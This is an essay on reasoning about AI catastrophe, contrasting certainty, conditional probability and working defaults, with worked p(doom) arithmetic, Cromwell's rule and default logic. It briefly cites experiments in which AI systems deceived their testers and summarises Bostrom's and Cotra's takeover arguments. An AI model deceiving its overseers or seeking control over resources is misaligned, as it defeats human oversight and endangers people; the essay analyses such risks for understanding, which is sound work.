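# Working defaults and certainty in reasoning about AI outcomes

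## Four things a claim about AI catastrophe can mean

A working default is a hypothesis that someone treats as true for a stated purpose, usually planning, until specified evidence against it turns up. They can do this while being far from certain that it is true. An electrician treats every wire as live until her meter shows otherwise, even though she knows that most of the wires she touches are dead.

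People who reason about advanced AI often use working defaults. Some start by assuming that building a superhuman AI system with present methods would end in catastrophe, and their listeners mistake this for a claim to know the future. This misunderstanding raises two questions. How does planning on a catastrophe differ from being certain of one, or from thinking it very likely? And when should someone who wants the best results on average act on such a default, and when should they work through the case afresh?

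### Superintelligence and "p(doom)"

ACS's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* defines superintelligence as AI that is more capable than humans, and adds that such systems may still be some distance away. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. The fear is that developers will build a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours and then be unable to stop it. "Catastrophe" here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control to AI.

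"P(doom)" is a person's estimated probability that advanced AI leads to such an outcome. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The article's opening bullet points give his figure for "this decade", which ends years sooner.

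Other well-known statements make different kinds of claims. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it. IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports his figure alongside the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That title makes a conditional claim without a percentage, while Hubinger gives an unconditional percentage with a deadline. Coxon's "could" is a weaker claim than either.

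King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, wants people to drop the term because it can refer to the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after someone builds a superintelligence, and these chances could differ greatly. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the number as a quick way to find out what sort of conversation to have. A developer who answers "below 1%" probably hasn't come across the arguments, while one who answers "80%" has, and the conversation can move on to what to do. That seems a fair but coarse use of the number, since two people who both answer "50%" may agree about almost nothing.

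### Credence, evidence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. By the standard convention, which Jackson sets out in *Settling the Unsettled*, 1 means maximal certainty that the claim is true and 0 means certainty that it is false. A credence need not be based on past frequencies, and an unprecedented event has none to base it on. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that someone whose p(doom) is 20% is about as unsure as a sports fan who would bet at 4 to 1 against a team.

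A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another holds. Let B stand for "someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's" and C for catastrophe. P(C given B) is then the probability of catastrophe supposing that someone builds it. Take these numbers, which are for illustration only and are nobody's forecast:

- P(B) = 0.6
- P(C given B) = 0.9
- C can come about only through B

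Multiplying gives P(C) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The remaining 0.46 consists of 0.06 for worlds where someone builds superintelligence and humanity survives, and 0.40 for worlds where nobody builds it by these methods.

Assuming that C comes only through B simplifies the arithmetic but is less realistic, because it leaves out superintelligence built by quite different methods. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (a post that recommends keeping P(C given B) separate from P(C)) objects that developers will use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so a figure for present techniques could drastically overstate the real risk.

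Philosophers do the same multiplication with other numbers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider someone who gives at most an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban keeps AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. That leaves at least 20% that it does become so. To hold the overall risk below 5%, this person must put the chance of surviving such AI at 75% or more, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. (Their "doom" is not quite the C above. It takes in near-extinction and loss of autonomy, leaves out mere political control by AI, and covers a few thousand years.)

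They also invent an "alignment fan", whose estimates amount to a 0.72 chance that extremely powerful AI arrives and a 0.30 chance that it then destroys humanity, which gives a p(doom) of 0.216. Someone who put the chance of arrival at 0.30 and the chance of destruction after that at 0.72 would have the same p(doom) but disagree with the alignment fan about both estimates. Yudkowsky also complains that people with the same figure "may have wildly different models".

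Credences should also change with evidence. Under the usual rule, conditionalization, a person who learns new evidence sets their credence in a claim to their old credence in it conditional on that evidence. Suppose developers devise a safety test for early versions of a system. Systems on course for catastrophe pass it 20% of the time, and harmless ones 80% of the time. If 90 of 100 futures in which someone builds superintelligence are catastrophic, the early system passes in 18 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Of the 26 passes, 18 end in catastrophe, so a pass should lower P(C given B) from 0.9 to about 0.69, which is still high.

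Expected utility connects credences to choices. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the recipe: multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, on whatever scale one chooses, and use the results to compare actions. Say that superintelligence that goes well is worth 100, a world without it 60, and catastrophe 0. A government that could settle the matter by itself would then compare:

- building: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
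- not building: 60

Building is the better choice only if P(C given B) is below 0.4. The overall figure of 0.54 is irrelevant to this comparison because it already includes a guess about whether anyone will build, which is what the government is deciding. Yudkowsky asks for "action-conditional doom" in place of p(doom), and Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant when choosing a strategy.

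### The four readings

Take the sentence "superintelligence will kill everyone". A speaker might mean any of the following.

- Flat certainty: catastrophe is certain. P(C) = 1.
- Conditional certainty: catastrophe is certain if anyone builds superintelligence. P(C given B) = 1.
- High conditional probability: catastrophe is very probable if anyone builds it. P(C given B) = 0.9.
- Working default: plan on catastrophe if anyone builds it, until shown otherwise.

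If catastrophe (C) can come only through someone building superintelligence (B), then anyone who is flatly certain of C must also be certain of B, and must believe that no treaty or technical obstacle has any chance of preventing it. Few people in the debate hold that view. Conditional certainty, the belief that C is certain if B happens, leaves open whether B will happen. If P(B) is 0.6, it gives P(C) = 0.6.

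The working default is a policy about how to reason, so it has no equation. Someone who adopts it might have a credence in catastrophe given B of 0.9, 0.5 or, like the electrician, something lower still. Philosophy has two similar concepts: outright belief, which is taking a claim as true in one's reasoning without attaching a number to it, and acceptance, which is choosing to reason from a claim in one context whether or not one believes it.

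The difference first affects how much people should be willing to bet. Someone who bets on catastrophe may not survive to collect, so the bets here are tickets that pay out on survival. One pays $100 if someone builds superintelligence and humanity survives, and its price is refunded if nobody builds superintelligence. Another pays $100 if there is no catastrophe, for whatever reason. The table shows the most a person should pay for each ticket if they care only about the average return. It also shows their credence after an early system passes the safety test.

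| Reading | P(C given B) | P(C) | Refundable ticket | Plain ticket | P(C given B) after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat certainty | 1 | 1 | $0 | $0 | 1 |
| Conditional certainty | 1 | 0.6 | $0 | $40 | 1 |
| High conditional probability | 0.9 | 0.54 | $10 | $46 | 0.69 |
| Working default, with a credence of 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | $10 | $46 | 0.69 |

The bottom two rows match, as they should, because a person who plans on catastrophe has adopted it as an assumption for planning and should still price a bet by their credence. Similarly, the electrician would happily bet that the next wire is dead but still test it with her meter. Planning on catastrophe is therefore not a sign of certainty. A better test is to offer the speaker a ticket that pays $100 on survival. Refusing to pay even a cent for it is a sign that they are certain, or that they don't like bets.

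A high conditional probability and a working default call for different responses to evidence, though the table cannot show this. After the passed test, people who hold either one have a credence of 0.69. Someone with the high conditional probability should review any plan that depended on 0.9, while someone with the working default may keep the plan until there is a defeater, which is evidence or a circumstance that makes the default no longer apply. Ideally, they wrote the defeater down in advance. They might have required, for example, that independent researchers can reliably read a system's goals before anyone scales it up, and one passed test doesn't meet that requirement. For the two kinds of certainty, the pass changes nothing, because evidence can't lower a probability of one.

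Political news affects a different part of the problem, P(B). Suppose the major powers sign a treaty and P(B) drops from 0.6 to 0.2. P(C) then falls to 0.18 under the high conditional probability and to 0.2 under conditional certainty, while P(C given B) stays the same in both cases. People holding either view would report a much lower p(doom) after the treaty without having changed their minds about how dangerous superintelligence is.

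The difference between the readings matters most for plans. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two projects. An alignment research programme would lower P(C given B) from 0.9 to 0.7, and a campaign for restrictions would lower P(B) from 0.6 to 0.5. With the same values as before (100, 60 and 0), doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.06 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 30. The research raises that to 42 and the campaign raises it to 35, so a foundation that puts P(C given B) at 0.9 should fund the research.

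If its directors are instead certain of catastrophe given B, they cannot consistently expect the research to help, because their certainty already covers futures in which the research is done and fails. For them, doing nothing and paying for research both come to 24, and the campaign comes to 30. Raising the probability of catastrophe given B from 0.9 to 1 therefore reverses the decision. For directors who hold flat certainty, every option comes to 0, so they have no basis for choosing between them.

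Directors with a working default assume for planning purposes that superintelligence would be fatal, so they fund the campaign, as the conditionally certain directors do. But their actual credence that it would be fatal is 0.9, which makes the campaign worth 35 and the research worth 42. The default therefore leaves them 7 worse off. If the research had lowered P(C given B) only to 0.85, it would have been worth 33, and the default would have done no harm because the campaign would have been the better option anyway.

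The directors don't have these figures. They would have to estimate how much the research helps, which takes time and staff, and they could easily get it wrong. Jackson, reviewing the philosopher Julia Staffel's work on belief, describes the appeal of treating a likely claim as true, which makes reasoning much easier and loses little accuracy when the possibility of error is small. But her example of a suitable context has low stakes, and a one-in-ten chance of survival is not an especially small possibility. If delay or mistakes in estimating the research's effect would lose the directors more than 7, they do better to keep the default and fund the campaign, but they should make the estimate if a week's work would settle the question.

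## What a probability of one commits a reasoner to

Raising the foundation directors' credence from 0.9 to 1 reversed their decision, and it would also change how they learn. Once they give a claim a probability of exactly 1, no evidence they thought possible beforehand can lower it under the ordinary rules of probability, however open-minded they are.

### Why certainty survives the evidence

Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the credence a person should have in H after learning E:

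P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

E can occur with H true or with H false, so P(E) is P(H and E) plus P(not-H and E). If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0, and P(not-H and E) must also be 0 because it can't be greater than P(not-H). P(E) therefore equals P(H and E), so P(H given E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E), is 1. The philosopher Pruss (2021) gives the corresponding proof that a hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0. Both proofs require P(E) to be above 0, because division by 0 is undefined.

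Numbers are easier to follow as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. To update, a person multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a finding is 20 times more likely if H is false than if it is true. Odds of 99 to 1 then become 99 to 20, a credence of 99/119, or about 0.83. The table extends this calculation to three such findings, each independent of the others.

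| Starting credence in H | Starting odds | After one finding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person who starts at 0.9999 barely moves after the first finding, but a fourth would bring her down to about 0.06. The person who starts at 1 has odds of 1 to 0, and multiplying the 0 by 20 leaves it at 0, so her probability stays at 1. Arbital's online explainer *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point about any finite ratio. Even a finding a billion times likelier if H is false would leave her probability at 1.

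### Where 1 lies in log odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* uses a scale that shows why evidence can't lower a probability of 1. The scale expresses probabilities in decibels, calculated as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 decibels, 0.99 is about 20 and 0.9999 is about 40. Updating on evidence becomes addition, and a finding 20 times more likely if H is false than if it is true subtracts 13 decibels. That finding lowers 0.99 from 20 decibels to 7 and 0.9999 from 40 to 27, but a probability of 1 is at infinity, and subtracting 13 leaves it there.

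Distances on this scale are amounts of evidence. It takes 10 decibels of evidence to get from 0.9999 to 0.99999 but only about 0.02 to get from 0.502 to 0.503, even though the first two numbers are closer together on the ordinary scale. A person who starts out undecided needs 60 decibels to reach odds of a million to one. Four or five findings, each 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would provide about that much, but no finite number of them would bring her to a probability of 1.

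### Bets and further inquiry

Suppose someone offers a bet that pays one cent if H is true and costs a larger sum if H is false. A person who cares only about the average return should accept a possible loss of up to 99 cents at a credence of 0.99, and up to $99.99 at 0.9999. At a credence of 1 there is no limit, so she should stake even her house to win the cent, because she assigns zero probability to losing it.

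The philosopher Timothy Williamson uses a harsher version, in which the person collects a penny but faces torture if the claim turns out false. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, objects that this proves too much, since a bad enough penalty would also rule out a credence slightly below 1. He thinks people dislike extreme risks for reasons that expected utility leaves out, so he would rather test intuitions on moderate losses and tiny gains. This is a fair objection, so refusing the bet doesn't show that someone lacks a credence of 1. But 1 is the only credence at which no loss, however large, would make the bet a bad one on average.

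Certainty also removes the reason to investigate, because an investigation has value to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change what they do. Suppose the government deciding whether to build superintelligence starts at a probability of 0.9. It should build only below 0.4, and one pass on the safety test would still leave it at 0.69, so a single test is worthless to it. Two independent passes would lower the probability to 0.36, and building would then be worth 64, against 60 for not building. The chance of two passes is 0.1, so the pair of tests is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 before the government pays for them.

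A government at 0.99 would need four passes before it changed its mind, and one at 0.9999 would need more still. At 1 no run of passes is long enough, and every test is worth exactly nothing. (The government might still pay for one to persuade its neighbours.)

Assigning a probability of one affects disputes as well as private decisions. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) recommends that two scientists who disagree look for an observation that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and let it settle the matter. He points out that they lose the chance of such an experiment if one of them is certain that what the other thinks possible is false.

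The proof does not cover evidence that had probability 0. Suppose someone was certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but finds herself alive some years after it arrives. She had given this probability 0, so updating by the formula would mean dividing 0 by 0. Rescorla (2024) is among the philosophers who study how to update in such cases. Karl Popper took conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division, and on his account a claim that had probability 1 can end up anywhere between 0 and 1 after evidence that had probability 0. So a person can stop being certain, but only after something happens that she had ruled out. Warning signs that she had thought even slightly possible, which are the ones that matter for planning, would have left her probability at 1.

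### Cromwell's rule

Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid" to hold a probability that no evidence could change. He proposed an extra rule for rational credences, that if a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should be given probability 0. This also rules out giving any of them probability 1, since the others would then have probability 0. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 wrote to the Church of Scotland asking it to consider that it might be mistaken. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page by a Cambridge University programme on risk, gives the usual wording, which allows 1 only for what logic can prove true and 0 only for what logic can prove false.

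Lindley's example is a long string of zeros and ones. One scientist is certain that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, he still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. His probabilities are consistent, but he hasn't learned from the data. A second scientist leaves the bias of the coin open, so she soon expects more zeros. But if the string runs 0, 1, 0, 1, she will keep giving each digit about an even chance, because she was certain that no digit depends on the one before. A third scientist allows each digit to depend on the one before, but will miss a pattern that repeats in threes. Each has ruled out a possibility, usually without noticing, and can't learn that it is true without first giving it some probability.

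Nobody can keep every possible pattern in mind, so Lindley recommends working with a simple model while its probability is near 1 and dropping it when unexpected data make it look less probable. He shows that if the chance that the model is wrong is ε, predictions that assume it is right differ by less than 2ε from predictions that allow for it being wrong. For the probability of a single event, the gap is at most ε, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If the model is 99% probable, assuming it is right therefore changes the forecast probability of any event by at most one percentage point.

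This is close to what the electrician does with her wires. But the bound covers only probabilities and doesn't account for the stakes. One percentage point hardly matters in a forecast of crop yields, but it may matter a great deal when the neglected 1% contains most of what is at stake.

### Three objections to the rule

Cromwell's rule exempts statements of logic. Lindley's example is the millionth digit of pi, which a long and accurate calculation can determine. Yudkowsky would allow no exemption. *Infinite Certainty* (de Blanc, 2008) quotes a passage in which he doubts that anyone could reach even 99.99% confidence in a statement like "53 is a prime number". To justify that confidence, a person would have to make 10,000 independent statements of the same sort, checking each in a new way, and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky expects they would be wrong more often.

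He seems right about people, who misread digits and trust faulty calculators. His proposal to remove 0 and 1 from probability theory is harder to accept. He concedes that mathematicians would have to rederive the theorems in which the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1. He answers that in real life the list of possibilities is never complete, since a die can land on its edge or a meteor can strike it. But "this toss lands heads and also doesn't" needs some probability, and 0 is the obvious one. It is less disruptive to keep 0 and 1 in the theory for contradictions and logical truths, and not to use them for beliefs about the world, which include forecasts about AI. Even a logically valid argument for catastrophe would make its conclusion certain only for someone who was certain of every premise.

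Anyone who follows the standard rule for updating breaks Cromwell's rule each time she learns something from observation. When she conditionalizes on E, her new credence in E is P(E given E), which is 1. The post *Radical Probabilism* calls the assumption that observations become certain "Dogmatism of Perception". This assumption is unrealistic, since people misread instruments and laboratories sometimes publish wrong results.

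The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out an alternative for uncertain observations. If q is the person's new credence in E, then:

new P(H) = q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not-E)

Suppose a company announces that its system has passed the safety test, and the government is 95% confident that the pass is genuine. The probability of catastrophe would be 0.69 given a genuine pass and 0.97 given a fail, so the government's estimate should be 0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.7. If a whistleblower later shows that the company doctored the results, the government can lower its confidence in the pass and raise its estimate. If it had conditionalized on the pass, it would have given the pass a probability of one, and conditionalizing on the whistleblower's evidence could not lower that.

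Jeffrey's rule can't remove a certainty a person already has, though it keeps her from acquiring new ones. If P(H) is already 1, then H has probability 1 given either a pass or a fail, and any weighted average of those two probabilities is also 1. Easwaran observes that moving to Jeffrey's rule therefore makes no difference to the usual arguments from learning.

The third objection uses cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. "Regularity" is the requirement that a person give credence 0 only to what she has ruled out completely. Easwaran's example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board with a vertical line through its exact middle. A strip around the line with a hundredth of the board's width has probability 1/100, and a strip with a millionth of the width has probability 1/1,000,000. The line lies inside every such strip, so its probability must be smaller than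 any positive real number. Yet the centre of the dart could land on it. Similarly, a fair coin tossed for ever could come up heads every time, though the probability of this is below 1/2ⁿ for every n.

In ordinary numbers both probabilities have to be 0. Some defenders of regularity, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, use infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Parker (2012), in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, shows that even with infinitesimals, regular probabilities can change when a set of outcomes is only moved or rotated. Easwaran adds that infinitesimals allow differences between credences that no real person's beliefs contain. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proves that every assignment of probabilities has trouble spots, such as zeros or infinitesimals for things that could really happen, and in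 *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) he rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. The debate continues, and Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, derives a contradiction from four claims in this area, three of which already had defenders.

Easwaran also answers the charge of stubbornness with a dilemma. If people can learn things to which they gave probability 0, such as exactly where the dart landed, then on Popper's account learning them can raise the probability of other claims above 0, so nobody is stuck. If people can never learn such things, because doing so would take infinitely precise eyesight, then it isn't stubborn to leave them at 0.

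The argument works for darts, but it doesn't carry over to large practical questions. Whether a catastrophe happens has two possible answers, and plenty of ordinary evidence bears on it. Lindley also worded his rule to allow for the dart. For a continuous quantity, it forbids assigning probability 0 to any range of values but permits it for single points. The claim that an endlessly tossed coin will eventually come up tails has probability 1 but could still be false. Infinite cases like this show that a probability of 1 need not mean complete certainty, but they don't support assigning probability 1 to a yes-or-no forecast.

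### How often people are right when they are certain

The rule matters partly because people who feel certain are wrong more often than they expect. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people questions such as which of two causes of death is more common, and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should be right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, people were right in about 85 to 90% of cases, which would justify odds between 6 to 1 and 9 to 1.

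Perhaps people use large numbers loosely. The psychologists checked this by lecturing one group on what odds mean, and the overconfidence remained. They also asked 19 people to bet real money on their answers, and 13 agreed. Those people were wrong on 12% of the questions to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better, where the stated odds allow for about 2%. (The experimenters let them off their losses.)

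Experts did no better in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which collected many thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Some experts may have written 0 when they meant "very unlikely", but very unlikely events should also happen less than 15% of the time.

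These figures don't apply to every kind of question. Gigerenzer and colleagues set out conditions under which overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses, and much depends on how the experimenter picks the questions. People are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on easy ones. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who soon find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. Forecasting superintelligence is hard and nobody has practised it, so Tetlock's experts are probably a better comparison than weather forecasters.

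Introspection won't reveal the problem either. Lindley cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that anyone with consistent probabilities must be certain they will be right as often as they expect over a long run of forecasts. This includes the scientist who has just seen 100 zeros in a row and still gives even odds that the next will be a one.

### The distance from 0.99 to 1

No evidence can change a credence of exactly 1, so a person who had one couldn't learn anything from these studies about the claim in question. Most people who say they are certain would give the results a little weight. They would also refuse to bet their house against a cent on the claim, though that may be weak evidence of their credence. They probably have a high credence and round it up when they speak.

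Listeners who round a speaker's 0.99 up to 1 make a larger mistake than it appears. In decibels of evidence, 0.99 is about 20 from even odds and infinitely far from 1. Someone at 0.99 can sensibly be asked what would bring her down to even odds, and two findings that each favor the opposite view by 20 to 1 would be more than enough. Someone at 1 could answer only by naming an event that she believes has no chance of happening.

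## What "if it is built" and "by default" add to a claim

People who aren't certain that a catastrophe will happen often show this by adding a condition, such as "if anyone builds it" or "by default". Listeners tend to drop the condition when they repeat the claim, partly because the condition can be unclear.

Doctors attach conditions too. When a surgeon says that a burst appendix kills, she is assuming that the appendix bursts, that nobody intervenes, and that circumstances are normal. Surgery and antibiotics save most patients, and a few people's bodies seal off the infection without help. A family who hear only "it kills" may despair in a hospital that could easily save the patient.

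In AI forecasts, "if anyone builds it" limits a claim to cases where someone builds the AI, and "without countermeasures" limits it to cases where nobody intervenes. "By default" can mean that nobody intervenes, that circumstances are normal, or both.

### The probability of an "if"

As before, let B stand for "someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's" and C for catastrophe. Logicians have a simple reading of "if B, then C", called the material conditional, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Philo of Megara. On this reading, the sentence is false when B happens without C and true in every other case, so it means the same as "B is false or C is true".

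The material conditional works well in mathematical proofs but badly in forecasts. Suppose a sceptic puts P(B) at 0.05 and P(C given B) at 0.1. Then:

P(not-B or C) = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955

She could truthfully say she is 95.5% confident that either nobody will build superintelligence or catastrophe will follow. Nearly all of that 95.5% comes from futures in which nobody builds it. If someone does, she gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving, so she is less pessimistic than her statement sounds. The table compares her with two other people, again assuming that C can come only through B.

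| View | P(B) | P(C given B) | P(C) | P(not-B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts both arrival and danger | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.955 |
| Expects arrival, doubts danger | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| Thinks arrival likely and very dangerous | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

The sceptic in the top row is more confident of the material conditional than the person in the bottom row, who thinks superintelligence would very probably be fatal. The probability of the material conditional is always at least as high as the probability of C given B, and exceeds it by P(not-B) × P(not-C given B). For the sceptic, the difference is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

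The material reading also makes the conditional hard to deny. Anyone who denied "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would have to claim that someone will build it and that people will survive, but plenty of people reject the sentence without expecting anyone to build superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives an older example, in which a person can deny "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" without committing herself to God's existence.

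The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a better account. He said that two people arguing about "if p, then q" add p hypothetically to what they know and then argue about q, so they are settling their credence in q given p. Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. The players call off the bet if the card is from another suit. The refundable ticket from the earlier betting example works the same way, so its value depends only on P(C given B). The sceptic should pay up to $90 for a ticket that pays $100 on survival.

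The logician Ernest Adams turned Ramsey's idea into a theory on which the probability of a simple conditional is the conditional probability. David Lewis proved in 1976 that this number can't in general be the probability that some fact about the world, stated by "if B, then C", is true. Suppose there were such a fact, and its probability matched the conditional probability whatever a person learned. After learning C, she would have to give it a probability of 1, since P(C given B and C) is 1. After learning not-C, she would have to give it 0. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C), which is P(C). In the bottom row of the table, P(C) is 0.54, but the conditional probability is 0.9.

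Adams and several later philosophers doubted that such conditionals are true or false. On their view, a speaker who asserts one is expressing confidence in C, supposing B. It is therefore more useful to ask the speaker for a probability for C given B than to argue over whether the sentence is true.

Supposing B still leaves open which futures to imagine. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives an example with 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. If a straw drawn at random is longer than 10 cm, is it shorter than 15 cm? Only one of the ten longer straws is, so the conditional probability is 1/10. Under Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, the probability is 91/100. For each 10 cm straw, only the most similar case in which the straw is longer counts, and in that case it is 11 cm long. The answer is therefore yes for all 90 of those straws, as well as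 for the 11 cm straw.

A forecaster makes a similar substitution if he pictures superintelligence arriving with the smallest possible change from the present, with one of today's companies building it next year. P(C given B) should also cover futures in which it takes thirty years and involves a dozen governments, with each future weighted by its probability.

### How new information cancels a default

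People can use the rule "birds fly" to conclude that a bird flies when they know nothing else about it. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed a formal system for such rules. Each rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. A reasoner who knows the prerequisite may draw the conclusion unless something she knows rules out the justification. If she knows only that Tweety is a bird, she may conclude that Tweety flies. If she then learns that Tweety is a penguin, she should withdraw that conclusion.

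Someone who says "by default" explicitly reserves the right to retract a conclusion in the light of further information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes people who reserve that right as reasoning defeasibly. Deductive logic doesn't allow such retraction, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call this property monotony. Default reasoning lacks it, which is why the field is called "non-monotonic logic".

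Many defaults have known exceptions. Antoniou gives an example from German law, under which the authorities usually expel a foreigner who commits a crime, but not if he is a political refugee. A default about AI could take the same form. Its prerequisite would be that someone builds superintelligence, its justification that the builders have no sound alignment method, and its conclusion that catastrophe follows. The rule would apply until someone shows that the builders have such a method, even if they have already found one.

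Adams and, later, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined defaults in terms of probability. On their reading, "birds fly" means that the probability of flying given being a bird is very high. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues similarly read "birds typically fly" as "almost all birds fly" in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996). This explains why new information can cancel a default, since a high probability for a whole class implies very little about a small part of it. If one bird in a hundred is a penguin, it can be true that 99% of birds fly and that no penguin does.

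Suppose that P(C given B) is 0.9. Let S mean that the builders have a sound alignment method and use it. Say that S holds in 8% of the futures in which someone builds superintelligence, and that it lowers the probability of catastrophe to 0.1. Out of 1,000 such futures:

| | Futures | Catastrophes | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With S | 80 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Without S | 920 | 892 | 0.97 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

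A speaker could call either 0.9 or 0.97 the risk "by default". The 0.9 includes the chance that someone finds a sound method, while the 0.97 is the risk if nobody does.

The difference would matter to a government deciding whether to build. On the earlier scale, a world without superintelligence is worth 60 and one where it goes well is worth 100. Building is worth 90 with S and about 3 without it. A government that knows only the 0.9 figure should refuse to build. If it could find out whether it had S, it would build in the 8% of cases where it did and gain 30 each time, so the information would be worth 2.4 before costs.

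The 0.97 doesn't determine the overall risk either. If ordinary research and commercial pressure produced S in 92% of futures, P(C given B) would be 0.92 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.97, or about 0.17, even though the risk without S would still be 0.97.

When two defaults conflict, logicians usually let the more specific one win, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, points out that one can consistently accept both a rule and its exception. Someone can therefore say, without contradiction, that superintelligence would by default be fatal and that it would probably go well if a sound alignment method were used.

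Evidence can also weaken a default without supporting the opposite conclusion. An object that looks red is probably red, but if a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to think so, though it might still be red. Suppose part of the case for catastrophe rests on experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers, and we then learn that the testers had told the systems to deceive. This would remove a reason to expect deception, but it wouldn't show that the systems are honest. A person could reasonably drop her default and still give catastrophe a high credence on other grounds.

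Kyburg and Teng, in *Evaluating Defaults*, object that the probabilistic reading misses how people use defaults. People conclude "Tweety flies" and then reason from it as a fact, which is harder to do with "Probably Tweety flies". They are right about this, but treating conclusions as facts can hide how uncertainty accumulates. An argument for catastrophe might have five steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it. Someone who accepts each step in turn reaches an unqualified conclusion, but the probability that all five hold is only about 0.59.

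The words "given the steps before it" are essential. Penguins are birds and birds nearly always fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins nearly always fly. Similarly, "superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours" and "an AI system with such goals usually causes a catastrophe" combine into a forecast only if the second claim holds for superintelligences in particular.

### Which default AI writers have in mind

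In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) called "Is the default outcome doom?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead over everyone else, that it could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources. He concluded that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome, which is a weaker claim than calling it probable. He was assuming that nobody had solved the problem of controlling such a system, and he then spent several chapters on ways to avoid the catastrophe.

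Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put her conditions in the title of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She assumed that companies race to build more powerful AI, that training with human feedback is enough to produce very powerful systems, and that companies take only basic safety measures. Any of these assumptions could be false even if her conclusion follows from them. A reader who expects companies to take much stronger safety measures could agree with her title and still have a low p(doom).

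Other writers claim that alignment, rather than catastrophe, is what happens by default. An unsigned post that an automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, is a weak authority on who believes what, but its distinctions are useful. "Alignment by default" could mean any of these:

- Intelligence itself brings good goals, so a badly misaligned superintelligence may be impossible.
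- Misalignment is possible, but companies that want to keep their customers will avoid releasing dangerous systems.
- Commercial pressure might not be enough, but it will be when combined with ordinary concern among employees, existing social norms and the usual policy responses.

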